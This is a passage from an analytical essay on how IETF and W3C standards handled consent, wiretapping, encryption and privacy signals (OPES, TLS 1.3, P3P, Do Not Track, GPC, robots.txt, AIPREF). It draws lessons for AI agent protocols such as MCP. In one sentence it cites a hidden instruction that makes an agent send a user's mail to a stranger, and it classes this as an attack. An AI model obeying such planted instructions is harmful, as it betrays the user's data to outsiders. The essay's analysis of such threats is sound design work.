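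That September the IESG raised RFC 1984 from an informational document to a Best Current Practice (IETF, *Recognising RFC1984 as a BCP*, 2015). In its announcement, *Document Action*, the IESG gave partly symbolic reasons and noted that the principles had held up well. They had, but for years the optional weak keys in TLS affected users more than the statement did.

The point about signature keys applies to a hotel guest's signed approval. If the company behind the host keeps the signing key on its own servers, the hotel can't tell whether the approval came from the guest or the company.

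### Wiretapping

The wiretapping question came from a working group designing how the parts of an internet telephone switch communicate. Many countries require telephone companies to let police listen to calls, and equipment makers had long built this capability into their products. In October 1999 the IESG put the question to all IETF participants, asking whether another organisation would do the work if the IETF refused, and whether it would be safer for the IETF to do it, with proper security and a reliable audit trail.

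Close to 500 people joined a mailing list on whether IETF standards should include wiretapping features, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Few argued strongly for the features and many argued against them, but a sizable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands. The IAB and IESG then announced in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000) that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards.

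Their first reason was that laws differ between countries, so a body with authority in one jurisdiction is better placed to do such work. Their other reasons concerned security. A tap has to work without alerting the sender, so the system can ensure privacy only while nobody uses the tap. A tap also makes the system more complex and therefore more prone to flaws. They added that existing network tools already made it easy to tap unencrypted traffic.

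The IETF refused to say whether wiretapping is wrong. It had no consensus on the question, and nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". It also left legality out of its definition of wiretapping, so a tap with a court order counts the same as a criminal's. But it did observe that people tend to use effective tools, including for purposes the designers never intended. This observation gives its wiretapping policy much of the support that a moral argument would have given.

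The IETF's refusal did not stop wiretapping. The two committees had asked for tapping designs to be published openly so that others could find their flaws, and in October 2004 Cisco, a maker of network equipment, published one in the IETF's own document series. The IESG attached a note referring readers to the 2000 policy for an explanation of why such designs are left to individual vendors. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it issued the refusal, was one of the design's three authors. Baker (2005), in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, pointed network operators to the design when one of them brought up the refusal. Publishing the design was consistent with the refusal, because equipment can conform to the IETF's standards without a tap, and anyone who has to build one can read how Cisco did it.

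The precedent is hard to apply to agents. The IETF defines wiretapping as happening only if neither the sender nor the recipient knows about the third party, and a "party" can be a person or equipment acting for a person. That distinction hardly matters with a telephone, but an employee's agent might be configured to send every message through the employer's gateway without the employee knowing, which isn't wiretapping if the agent counts as the party.

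### Consent as a condition of standardisation

The IETF came closest to making consent a condition of standardisation during a dispute about web caches, which store copies of popular pages near their readers. Around 2000, several companies wanted caches to also alter pages, for example to remove viruses, translate text or insert local news. They asked the IETF to form a working group called Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES). One participant called the idea "deeply evil". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, warned that a service approved by only one side could help a state censor the web without readers knowing.

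The IAB neither endorsed the group nor asked for its rejection. *IAB Architectural and Policy Considerations for Open Pluggable Edge Services* (Floyd and Daigle, 2002) set out nine points that any OPES standard had to address. The first required either the website or the reader's software to explicitly authorise each service. The IAB also wanted both ends to be able to find out what a service had done, and readers to be able to get the original page where one existed.

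Floyd and Daigle used an example to explain why one side's consent isn't enough. A reader requests a paper on computer viruses by the security researcher Steve Bellovin, but a scanner the reader authorised blocks it. The reader can't easily tell whether the paper contains a virus, the scanner mistook a discussion of viruses for a virus, or an attacker altered the scanner to reject everything Bellovin writes. Bellovin has the strongest reason to find out but may not know the scanner exists. A hotel would be in Bellovin's position if a guest's agent silently discarded all its offers.

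They also answered the objection that dishonest developers would ignore the rules. They replied that developers can also modify routing software to send out false routes, and nobody takes that as a reason not to standardize routing. In their view, designers should help the network detect misbehaviour as far as possible and address misuse directly elsewhere.

The IETF formed the group on condition that it address the nine points, according to an early draft of its reply, Barbir and Rousskov (2003), in *OPES Treatment of IAB Considerations*. The final reply, Barbir and Rousskov (2004), in *Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES) Treatment of IAB Considerations*, shows what became of consent once engineers had to write it into a protocol:

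- One side MUST consent to each OPES machine, but the requirement can't stop a machine that breaks the rules.
- Each OPES system MUST leave a trace in the messages it handles, identifying itself. A machine that hides its presence simply leaves none.
- A website can sign its pages so that any change is detectable, but signing is expensive and somebody has to check the signature.
- No mechanism can detect a machine that copies a page without changing it.

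The group made direct notices to websites optional. Such notices would have needed a new protocol and might have doubled the number of messages a website had to process. An earlier scheme for telling websites how often caches served their pages had failed to spread because it left out the visitor details that websites wanted.

Dawkins (2004), a reviewer, called the consent section of a draft "unresponsive to the IAB concern" because it gave cases where consent was impractical but none where it made sense.

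Developers mostly used the Internet Content Adaptation Protocol (ICAP) instead, which did the same job and was already in wide use when Elson and Cerpa (2003) documented it in *Internet Content Adaptation Protocol (ICAP)*. The document says only that changes SHOULD have the consent of the website or the user. The IESG allowed publication with a note that the protocol didn't address the IAB's concerns. Most popular web caches and similar programs support ICAP, according to *ICAP (Internet Content Adaptation Protocol)*, a page from the makers of Squid, a popular cache. Alex Rousskov, the developer credited with Squid's ICAP support, also co-wrote the OPES group's reply on consent.

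Meanwhile, OPES co-chair Hansen (2006) wrote in *where is OPES?* that the group had "extended past the point of ennui" and needed to shut down. It closed in March 2007, as the IETF announced in *WG Action* (2007).

None of these documents shows a developer rejecting OPES because it required consent and ICAP only recommended it. ICAP also had a head start, and by 2006 the OPES group was working on email, which few of its members seemed to care about. The case does show that the IETF can make consent a condition of its approval, and that developers can do without that approval. MCP is closer to ICAP than to OPES, since it was in wide use before the IETF took up agent protocols and most of MCP's advice on confirmation is a SHOULD.

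Encryption eventually did more for one-party consent than the MUST had. Floyd and Daigle had noticed that if web pages were encrypted between the two ends, a machine in the middle could alter them only if one end gave it the keys. Most web pages are now encrypted this way. A company that wants to scan its employees' encrypted web traffic normally has to install its own certificate on their laptops first. But the consent comes from whoever administers the laptop, who may not be the person using it.

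### Pervasive monitoring

Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance led the IETF to take its best-known stance. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded the IETF's consensus that such monitoring is an attack and that protocol designers should make it harder where they can. The document went through the IETF's full consensus process, whereas the statements of 1996 and 2000 had come from its leading committees. That partly answers people who doubt that a few engineers may speak for everyone.

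Farrell and Tschofenig defined "attack" in technical terms, as behaviour that subverts what the communicating parties intend without their agreement. The motive doesn't matter, because spy agencies, advertising companies and criminals can all use the same techniques, and a protocol that let in a well-meaning monitor would let in the others too. The IETF could therefore oppose mass surveillance in its designs without deciding whether any government was justified in conducting it. The definition still encodes a value, because it puts the agreement of the people communicating first.

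RFC 7258 places only a light duty on designers: they must be able to explain, if asked, how they considered monitoring, but they don't have to add a section about it to their specifications. They also shouldn't make networks unmanageable. Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledged that the IETF doesn't control what people deploy, and left legal and political remedies to others. Encrypted web traffic grew greatly in the following years, but free certificates and browser warnings also encouraged it, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from RFC 7258.

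A hidden instruction that makes an agent send a user's mail to a stranger is an attack by this definition. A host that books a room without asking the guest is harder to classify. It is an attack if the guest is the communicating party, because the host has subverted the guest's intent, but not if the host is the party, because no outsider has interfered.

### Encryption in HTTP/2

The IETF's new concern about monitoring soon came up in its work on HTTP/2. Before Snowden, according to Nottingham, the working group tacitly understood that the protocol would work with or without encryption and that developers would choose. In November 2013, as the group's chair, he proposed using HTTP/2 only for secure web addresses. Nottingham (2013) defended this as the best chance of progress but promised to follow a different consensus if the group reached one.

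The objections came quickly. Snell (2013) thought the response to the surveillance revelations looked like "knee-jerk security theater", because encryption would deal with only a small part of the problem. Trace (2013), an engineer at Microsoft, wanted to encourage encryption but keep the new standard as widely usable as the old one. Others worried that the measures would be too weak. In *IETF 88 HTTP Security* (2013), a participant's notes of that month's discussion, a speaker who was probably Roberto Peon calls encryption without proof of the server's identity "the new cleartext".

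By 2014 Nottingham himself was arguing against a mandate, and the group left it out. The IETF's record of the decision describes a "somewhat uneasy (but also pragmatic) consensus". The main justification was that, under the group's charter, the new version was expected to serve existing uses of HTTP. The group couldn't agree to require encryption, but it never decided that encryption was unimportant. As a compromise, it developed an optional way to encrypt connections to ordinary web addresses. *Opportunistic Security for HTTP/2* (Nottingham and Thomson, 2017) presented this method as an experiment that remained vulnerable to active attacks.

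At the time of the decision, one browser maker intended to require secure addresses, one was also interested in the compromise, and one was interested in allowing unencrypted connections. Yet daniel.haxx.se's *tls in http2* (2015) reports that by March 2015 browsers used HTTP/2 only with encryption. A year later, a developer complained on the group's mailing list about this "de facto requirement". Nottingham (2016) replied that the group had decided not to require encryption and that the complaint wasn't relevant to its current work.

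Browser makers may have had reasons besides privacy for requiring encryption. It also made HTTP/2 more reliable, because older machines in the network often mishandled a new protocol if they could read it. In 2022 the IETF published HTTP/3, which has no unencrypted version because it runs over a transport protocol that always encrypts. By then, browsers had for years been enforcing the encryption requirement that the IETF had failed to adopt in 2014.

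### Passive decryption and TLS 1.3

Banks and other large companies often record traffic inside their own data centres to find faults and detect fraud. Older versions of TLS gave them a convenient way to read it. The browser could encrypt a secret with the server's long-term key, so a monitoring machine or a thief with a copy of that key could decrypt every connection, including old recordings.

In 2014 the IETF's TLS group decided to drop this method from the next version, TLS 1.3. Two years later Andrew Kennedy, who worked for a US financial industry association, asked the group to keep it. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson answered no, saying that the group was trying to build a more secure internet and that the request came late.

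In simplified form, the method that TLS 1.3 uses for a new connection is:

```
browser picks a secret c and sends g^c
server picks a secret s and sends g^s
both calculate the shared key g^(c·s)
```

The calculation uses a mathematical group in which an eavesdropper who sees g^c and g^s can't feasibly work out c, s or the shared key. If the server picks a new *s* each time and then deletes it, someone who later steals the server's long-term key still can't read old traffic. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy, and the IAB and IESG said in 1996 that it is generally incompatible with key escrow.

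Some engineers then proposed letting a server reuse one *s* for many connections and give a copy to the monitoring machine, which could calculate every key from the g^c it saw. Another proposal would have let the browser agree to monitoring first. The TLS group adopted neither, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. Later that year ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published a variant that reused *s*. ETSI first called it eTLS but renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected.

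Browsers and large websites adopted TLS 1.3 quickly. It is much harder to tell how many companies use the ETSI variant, because it is meant for private data centres, where outside researchers can't measure traffic. Companies could instead keep an older version of TLS or collect records on the servers themselves.

An unmodified browser can connect to a server that uses the variant. The browser could notice the same g^s on two visits, but a single connection looks normal. A rule against secret copying in an agent protocol would have the same weakness if a company could break it without changing the messages. The banks also had a legitimate need, and a bank that has to audit its own agents will have a similar one. If an agent protocol's designers refuse to provide for auditing, they should expect another organisation to do so.

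### Three patterns, tested

In these cases, the IETF often framed a value in terms of a technical threat and sometimes expressed one by refusing a feature. Sometimes a few large companies decided the outcome.

| Case | Value stated as a technical threat | Value expressed by refusing a feature | Outcome decided by a few large implementers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption limits, 1996 | Mostly, alongside commercial and policing arguments | No; TLS 1.0 still offered weak keys | No; export law mattered more |
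| Wiretapping, 2000 | Partly; differing national laws were the first reason | Yes | Partly; Cisco published its own design |
| OPES, 2002 | Partly; the IAB also required consent outright | No; the IAB set conditions | Unclear; many programs already used ICAP |
| Pervasive monitoring, 2014 | Yes | No | Unclear |
| HTTP/2, 2015 | Yes, but no mandate followed | No; the browser makers refused instead | Yes |
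| TLS 1.3, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Partly; companies decide inside their own networks |

Framing a value as protection against a threat let people with different politics agree, but in the case of HTTP/2 they accepted the threat and still rejected a requirement to counter it. This approach works best when the threat comes from outsiders. Most disputes about an agent's consent are between a user and the company whose software acts for that user, and the IETF's definitions of wiretapping and attack don't settle which of them to protect.

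The refusals are the best evidence that a standards body can stick to a position. The IETF kept wiretapping and the banks' method for decrypting recordings out of its standards, though it couldn't stop Cisco or ETSI from publishing their own designs. But refusing a feature is easier than requiring one, because the IETF adds features only with rough consensus, so disputed ones normally stay out. That rule protected privacy in these two cases, but it also kept a requirement to encrypt out of HTTP/2.

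This makes the first version of an agent protocol important. MCP has no standard field for a person's approval, so under the IETF's rule a deadlock would leave it without one. If the first version had required that field, anyone who wanted to remove it would have needed consensus. The record therefore supports people who want to keep dangerous features out of a protocol more than people who want to add safeguards to an existing one.

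The third pattern is clearest in HTTP/2, where browser makers gave users more protection than the standard required. With ICAP, however, developers settled on a protocol with a weaker consent rule before the IETF could finish a stricter one.

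## What happened when web standards carried consent and privacy rules

Most of the IETF's disputes were about outsiders reading traffic. Several web standards came closer to the issues agents now raise, with rules about what a company may do with a person's data and whether it has to ask first. Researchers measured how browsers and websites responded to some of these rules.

### Privacy policies written for browsers

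In 2002 the W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a format in which a website could state its privacy policy for software to read. The browser would compare the policy with its user's wishes, which would spare the user several pages of legal prose. A full policy was a long structured file. A site could also send a compact policy, a string of short codes about its cookies:

```
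Set-Cookie: visitor=8f31
P3P: CP="CAO PSA OUR"
```

A site sends the browser `CAO` to say that visitors can see their contact details and some other data the site holds on them. `PSA` means that the site analyses visitors' behaviour under pseudonyms, and `OUR` means that it keeps the data to itself.

Internet Explorer, then the most popular browser, used these codes to decide which cookies to accept. By default, versions 6 to 8 rejected a cookie from a third party, such as an advertising company, if it came without a compact policy or if the policy disclosed the collection of identifiable data without offering a choice. This gave websites a strong reason to send codes but much less reason to make them accurate. The standard required sites to make these statements in good faith, but browsers couldn't check whether they did.

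For *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and wrote a program to check them for codes the standard didn't define, missing required codes, and codes that contradicted each other. The program found at least one of these errors on 11,176 sites, or 34%.

The policy shown above is one of the faulty ones, because it omits what kind of data the site collects and how long the site keeps that data. Microsoft recommended the policy on its support pages as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies, and it appeared 2,756 times. Amazon sent the single code `AMZN`, which means nothing in P3P, and Facebook's entire policy in 2009 was `HONK`.

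Internet Explorer's default filter let through 98% of the faulty policies. It searched only for combinations of codes it considered unsatisfactory, so an invalid code such as `HONK` didn't trigger it. Leon and colleagues thought a stricter browser would have pushed sites to correct their errors, though sites might have replaced them with errors that a program can't detect.

A blog post offered readers a compact policy that would pass any privacy setting, and 4,360 sites in the sample sent it. The policy contained no errors of form, but when the researchers checked 30 of those sites, they could find no human-readable privacy policy at 15 of them, and none of the policies they did find properly matched the codes in the compact policy.

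Most of the sample came from the records of a privacy search engine, so it wasn't random. Six domains produced almost 40% of the faulty policies, and the error rate falls to 24% when counted by domain. But the program could catch only careless falsehoods, so the share of untrue policies was probably higher than either figure.

P3P even had some legal backing, as regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on. But by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceptive privacy policies, hadn't brought a case over a deceptive P3P policy. The W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

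A mandatory approval field in a hotel booking would invite the same kind of copying from blogs and support pages.

### Rules attached to a location, or a question asked first

Two standards bodies dealt with location data in almost opposite ways. The IETF's GEOPRIV working group attached the user's rules to the data. In its format, a location travels with instructions such as these, slightly simplified:

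```
<usage-rules>
  <retransmission-allowed>no</retransmission-allowed>
  <retention-expires>2026-12-06T09:00:00Z</retention-expires>
</usage-rules>
```

Whoever receives the location learns that the user forbids passing it on and wants it deleted by the given time.

The W3C's Geolocation API, which web pages use to request a user's location, has no fields for privacy rules. The page calls a function, the browser asks the user whether to share the location with the site, and the page gets either coordinates or an error. Doty, Mulligan and Wilde (2010) report in *Privacy Issues of the W3C Geolocation API* that the IETF endorsed a proposal to include privacy rules, but the W3C group rejected it in a contentious vote. Opponents thought the rules were too complex for web developers and ordinary users.

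The group's leaders also rejected a proposal to have websites send a statement of purpose that the browser could display beside the question. Opponents feared that people would lose trust in their browsers when sites broke promises the browser couldn't enforce. One of the three researchers had argued for such statements, so their report isn't disinterested.

The W3C did keep duties for websites, but stated them in prose. A site that used the interface had to disclose "clearly and conspicuously" that it was collecting locations, how long it kept them and whether it shared them. It needed the user's permission to use the data for any new purpose. On paper, these requirements were as binding as the requirement that browsers ask for permission.

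Doty and colleagues then found that both browsers with the feature, Firefox and the iPhone's Safari, asked users for permission before revealing their location. Of 22 websites that used the interface, none explained its practices before the permission request appeared. Only four mentioned location data in a privacy policy, and nine triggered the request as soon as the page loaded.

Twenty-two sites is a small sample, and the specification was still a draft. But compliance with the two duties differed about as much as it could, even though both came from the same document. The most likely explanation is that the browser's code sits between the website and the phone's GPS receiver, so the requirement to ask became a step in the program, while the requirement to explain depended on website owners writing something that no software would check for. Doty and colleagues call these functional and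 non-functional requirements, respectively.

The success was also narrow. The browser showed the user which site was requesting their location, but not why. If the user had set the browser to remember their permission, a site that later started selling locations could not make the browser request it again. The interface always sent exact coordinates, although a weather forecast needs only a town.

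The web never tried GEOPRIV's rules, so nobody knows whether sites would have obeyed them or whether the IETF's approach would have worked better than the W3C's. Sites that ignored a paragraph of the W3C specification could have ignored GEOPRIV's `retransmission-allowed` field just as easily, though the field would at least have stopped them from claiming that they didn't know the user's wishes. GEOPRIV's format is used in emergency calling, but callers there want to be found and have little use for the rules.

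The host in an agent protocol is in the same position as the browser, because no tool call reaches the hotel until the host sends it. A rule that hosts must ask the user first could therefore work as the location question did. But browser makers lost little by asking, while the maker of TripHelper may lose a commission. Most of the open-source hosts that Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi examined didn't require the user to approve a call.

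### One bit that nobody had to obey

Do Not Track was simpler than either. A browser with the setting turned on added a line to every request:

```
DNT: 1
```

The line was a request to the receiving site, and the advertising companies embedded in it, not to track the user. Firefox offered the setting in early 2011. According to the technology news site LWN, Internet Explorer and Safari followed within months and Chrome in November 2012. The W3C set up a working group in September 2011 to settle the details. Unlike the location question, the signal did not withhold any data, so a site that ignored it received the same data, including cookies, as a site that obeyed it.

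Advertisers were willing to discuss an opt-out while they expected few people to use it. In mid-2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn the Do Not Track signal on by default. The group's draft required the signal to express the user's own preference, but a receiver can't tell a default from a choice, since both arrive as `DNT: 1`. One of the specification's editors wrote a patch that made Apache, a widely used web server, discard the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Yahoo announced that it would also ignore the signal from that browser. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015, after the signal had lost most of its support.

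The other dispute was over what "track" meant. Advertising groups were willing to stop targeting adverts based on a person's browsing, but wanted to keep collecting much of the data. Privacy advocates thought that collecting the data was itself tracking. People also disagreed about whether a shop was tracking its own customers if it recorded what they looked at. The main advertising alliance left the group in September 2013.

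The W3C produced two documents on Do Not Track. One defined the signal, and the other, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), defined a set of practices "to which a server may claim adherence". A company could therefore read the signal correctly without accepting the second document's account of what the signal asked for. The signal's specification included a standard reply that a server could send to say it was disregarding the request.

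According to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*, the group closed on 17 January 2019, after a last attempt to show that the signal could help websites manage consent under European law. The final version of W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* gives insufficient deployment as the reason for going no further. When the wording of that notice was discussed, Roy Fielding quoted a colleague's plainer explanation that too few sites were willing to adopt the specification and browsers had stopped developing it. Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand* also faults browser companies for making little attempt to build the part of the specification that would have let a site ask for an exception. Baycloud sells consent software and had hoped for a market, but the W3C's notice supports it on this point.

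The law did little to help. From 2014, California required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, and many complied by stating that they didn't respond.

### The same bit with a law behind it

In 2020 a group of researchers, publishers and browser makers introduced Global Privacy Control (GPC). Its signal looks like this:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

Global Privacy Control is technically much the same as Do Not Track, and largely the same companies receive it. But the California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information, and the state's regulators treat the signal as such a request. The act also defines "sell" and "share", so advertisers and privacy advocates didn't have to agree on definitions in a working group.

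California's attorney general brought the first case over GPC in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, has since taken over much of the enforcement. According to its *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), the agency alleged that Hertz failed to process opt-out signals and put needless obstacles in the way of people who opted out manually. Hertz must now test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and phones, and publish how many requests came from signals.

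The vehicle maker Polaris paid $910,986 in a case that also covered ignored privacy signals. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reports that the agency saw that clicking "Decline All" on the company's site triggered a Meta tracking pixel, a hidden element that notifies Meta of the visit. The joint investigation also led to Minnesota's first case under its privacy law.

These cases show that ignoring the signal can now cost a company money, but not that most companies obey it. Four years after the Sephora case, a brand as large as Hertz was still paying to settle such claims.

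The measurements of compliance are patchier than the list of fines. *PrivAudit* and two other works touch on it, each from a different angle:

- *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) sent the signal to the websites of US banks and found 64 that respected it. In the same study 1,454 banks, or 70%, allowed third-party cookies. California's act exempts much of the data that banks hold, so this isn't a count of violations, but it does suggest how few companies act on the signal when they may not have to.
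- *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) quotes a measurement in which turning on GPC at first cut "intractable" cookies, a kind of tracking cookie that is hard to refuse, by 30% on average. Rejecting consent banners on later visits could remove a further 32%.
- *PrivAudit* (2026) cites an audit of the advertising industry's own system for passing on Californians' opt-outs. It found that 90% of advertising and analytics domains never read the opt-out.

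The audit didn't test GPC, but it points to a problem that GPC shares. A website can receive the signal, record it correctly and pass it to thirty advertising companies that never check it. A guest's instruction to a chain of agents could likewise be ignored at any handoff.

Regulators are now turning to browsers as well. Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox already support GPC, but the most widely used browsers support it only through add-ons. The California Opt Me Out Act, in force from January 2027, requires browsers to offer an easy-to-use signal. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) also proposed rules that would recognise GPC by name and make businesses honour a signal before they deploy trackers used to sell or share data. If a site loads its trackers before it reads the signal, it has already given the data away. The public has until 20 January 2027 to comment on the proposal.

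Brave turns Global Privacy Control (GPC) on by default, much as Microsoft did with Do Not Track. In 2012 Yahoo could simply announce that it would ignore Microsoft's default signal, but a company that ignores Brave's in California today has to be ready to defend that decision before a regulator.

### A promise the W3C declined to require

The dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) was about whether the W3C should demand a promise from its members in return for a standard. EME lets a web page play copy-protected video. The page requests a decryption module from the browser, and the module generates a licence request. The page sends this request to the video company's server, which returns a key that only the module can use. The W3C standardised the interface and left the module secret and proprietary.

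The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, worried that researchers could be sued for explaining security flaws they found in the module, which runs in nearly every browser. American law forbids breaking copy protection, in many cases even for an otherwise legal purpose. The EFF proposed a covenant under which members would promise not to use this law against people doing lawful work, including security research and adapting video for disabled viewers, unless they also had some other legal complaint. It modeled the covenant on the W3C's patent policy, under which members already promise not to charge for patents that a standard needs.

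Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and then the W3C's director, approved EME in July 2017 without the covenant. He had argued that video companies would use copy protection anyway, and that users were safer with a module that the browser could restrict than with a separate app. The EFF appealed, and members voted for the first time on whether to uphold a director's decision. Of the 185 that voted, 108 (58.4%) supported publication, 57 (30.8%) opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day.

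The W3C did include some protections for users. EME requires browsers to let people clear the identifiers that modules store and to keep those identifiers separate for each website. These rules govern how browser makers' software behaves, whereas the covenant would have limited the participating companies' right to sue, which several of them wanted to keep.

The covenant never took effect, so we don't know whether it would have protected researchers. The vote is better evidence about when a standards body has leverage. The main browsers already supported the interface by 2017, so if the W3C had refused to publish it, the companies would have kept the technology and lost only the W3C label they wanted. The W3C chose to publish years before it endorsed its principles on ethics and privacy.

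If the covenant had passed, it would have bound the companies that write the software by contract, which no message field can do. The foundation that hosts MCP and A2A could ask something similar of its members.

### What websites ask of crawlers

In the web's early years the Dutch engineer Martijn Koster proposed that a site publish a file, `robots.txt`, telling crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) which parts to leave alone. The IETF made it a formal standard in 2022 as RFC 9309. A site that wants to keep out OpenAI's training crawler writes:

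```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Nothing stops the crawler from fetching the pages anyway. RFC 9309 says outright that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

The convention worked fairly well for search engines, which needed websites' goodwill and lost little by skipping a few pages. An AI model developer loses more by complying, because the forbidden text may be exactly what it wants, and it has less to offer websites in return. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew study of Google searches from March 2025, in which people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

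Websites responded by restricting AI crawlers. According to *terms.txt*, the share of text covered by these restrictions in several large training collections rose from almost nothing to more than 5% in the year to April 2024. Among the most actively maintained sites, it reached more than a quarter.

Some crawlers obey robots.txt more than others. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports earlier findings that major AI crawlers generally respect the file, while AI bots as a whole comply only moderately. Some of the breaches came from impostors using another crawler's name. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the files on their own servers and found that compliance differed between categories of bots. In one such experiment, researchers at Duke University followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to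 obey strict rules than mild ones, and AI search crawlers rarely fetched the file.

`robots.txt` can also only ask a crawler to stay away. It has no way to allow a page in search results but not in a training set, which is the gap that the IETF's AI Preferences group (AIPREF) set out to fill in early 2025. In its draft format, a publisher who wants that combination writes:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
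```

In *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, Keller and Thomson (2026) acknowledge that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences" and that preferences aren't a security mechanism. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. If there is no statement, the preference is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify what a company should assume. The format is case-sensitive, so a publisher who types `Train-AI=n` has expressed no preference.

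The group has found it hard to agree even on a non-binding signal. It planned to finish in August 2025, but by the IETF meeting that November, a final call for agreement had failed and the target had moved to August 2026. The chairs acknowledged that the disagreements ran deeper than they had realised. According to the minutes of another IETF meeting in March 2026, the group had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary but made little progress between in-person sessions. The August 2026 draft defined only two categories, training and search, and still carried a notice that it did not reflect consensus. *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026), a post on a Japanese marketing blog, reported in September that the next draft had three categories.

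According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), the group has nearly settled the definition of "AI training" and, after a more heated discussion, has provisionally agreed on most of the definition of "search". It is still arguing about everything an AI system does with a page after training, such as consulting it to answer a question. As with "track", the hardest definition to agree on is the one that covers what companies most want to do next.

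On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a shared signal that Kelley proposes in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Publishers would use the existing `robots.txt` format but name a purpose where they would normally name a crawler. The proposal is not one of the group's adopted drafts and has no formal standing in the IETF. Cooper notes that this may not matter if the four companies support it by 2027 as planned, because publishers will adopt whatever those companies read. She also points out that it has no counterpart for search, although Google and Microsoft together run almost the entire web search market and could have offered one.

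OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and describes the signal as applying to training. Google will also apply it to grounding, in which Gemini draws on a page while composing an answer, according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). The same line in a publisher's file will therefore opt it out of different uses at different companies. Microsoft is withdrawing its older opt-outs on 1 March 2027, and sites that relied on them will have to switch to the new signal or lose their protection.

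The argument about defaults has also come back. Cloudflare, which provides delivery and security services for many websites, has announced that it will add a line stating AI preferences to the `robots.txt` files it manages for customers. An AI company that doesn't want to comply can argue, as Yahoo did, that the publisher never chose this. Keller and Thomson don't resolve the dispute, but they advise recipients not to assume whose preference they are reading unless the source is explicit.

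Some people don't want the IETF's work on AIPREF to succeed. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) writes for the EFF that automated access to public information is a central benefit of an open internet, and supports tools for finding, preserving and studying what is online. A publisher's consent rule restricts other people, sometimes including researchers and archives. AIPREF protects the publisher whose site is visited, whereas a consent field in MCP would mostly protect the person whose agent is calling.

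### Gatekeepers, law, definitions and cost

The table compares the rules that reached a published or draft standard. It omits the EME covenant because the W3C never imposed it.

| Rule | Gatekeeper | Legal force | Agreed definition | Cost of obeying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P: sites state their policy truthfully | Internet Explorer, but it checked little | On paper; no US case by 2010 | Yes, in detail | Some sites would lose cookies | At least a third of compact policies faulty |
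| Geolocation: browsers ask first | The browser | Not needed | Yes | Low | Both browsers asked |
| Geolocation: sites explain their use | None | Weak | Roughly | Low | None of 22 sites did so up front |
| Do Not Track | None | Only a duty to disclose the response | No | High for advertisers | Too little deployment to continue |
| Global Privacy Control | None | Yes, with fines | Yes, by statute | High for advertisers | Partial |
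| `robots.txt` | None in the standard | Uncertain | For crawling, not for AI use | Low for search, higher for AI training | Varies with the type of bot |

The light burden of complying is the weakest of the four explanations. Any of the 22 websites could have explained its use of locations in one sentence above a button, and none did. A lighter burden does help to explain why search engines followed the rules more than AI crawlers did, but search engines also had a continuing reason to stay on good terms with publishers.

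An agreed definition isn't enough. P3P had the most detailed vocabulary of these standards, with codes for telemarketing and for how long a site kept data, yet thousands of sites sent codes that made no sense. Do Not Track was badly hurt by the lack of an agreed definition of "tracking", but a definition seems to matter mainly because others can act on it. A regulator can fine a company for selling data after an opt-out, but would have struggled to fine one for "tracking".

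The cleanest comparison, between Do Not Track and GPC, suggests that legal backing matters. Browsers send almost the same message with either signal, to much the same companies, but only GPC has led to fines and court-style orders to change how a website works. However, the statute behind GPC introduced both a definition and penalties, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Nobody has published a measurement of the same websites under both signals. P3P also shows that a law has little effect when regulators don't enforce it.

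The clearest difference between the good result and the bad ones is that the good one had a gatekeeper that could check whether its conditions were met. Internet Explorer was also a gatekeeper, but it couldn't check whether a site's policy was true. For location, the browser held the data the site wanted and could verify the user's consent because it had requested that consent itself. This is a plausible reading of the record more than a finding, because there was only one clear success, and it relied on two browsers doing something easy in their own software.

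This history suggests how to divide the work for the hotel booking. The host should ask the guest before a purchase, because it can hold back the call until the guest answers, but this depends on someone being able to make the host comply. A hotel that refuses calls without an approval field is in the same position as Internet Explorer when it blocked third-party cookies that lacked a P3P policy. Once the hotel has the guest's name and dates, no intermediary can block what it does with them, so a rule about their use will depend on a regulator willing to bring cases, as California's has been with GPC.

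## What a protocol can check about consent, disclosure and safety

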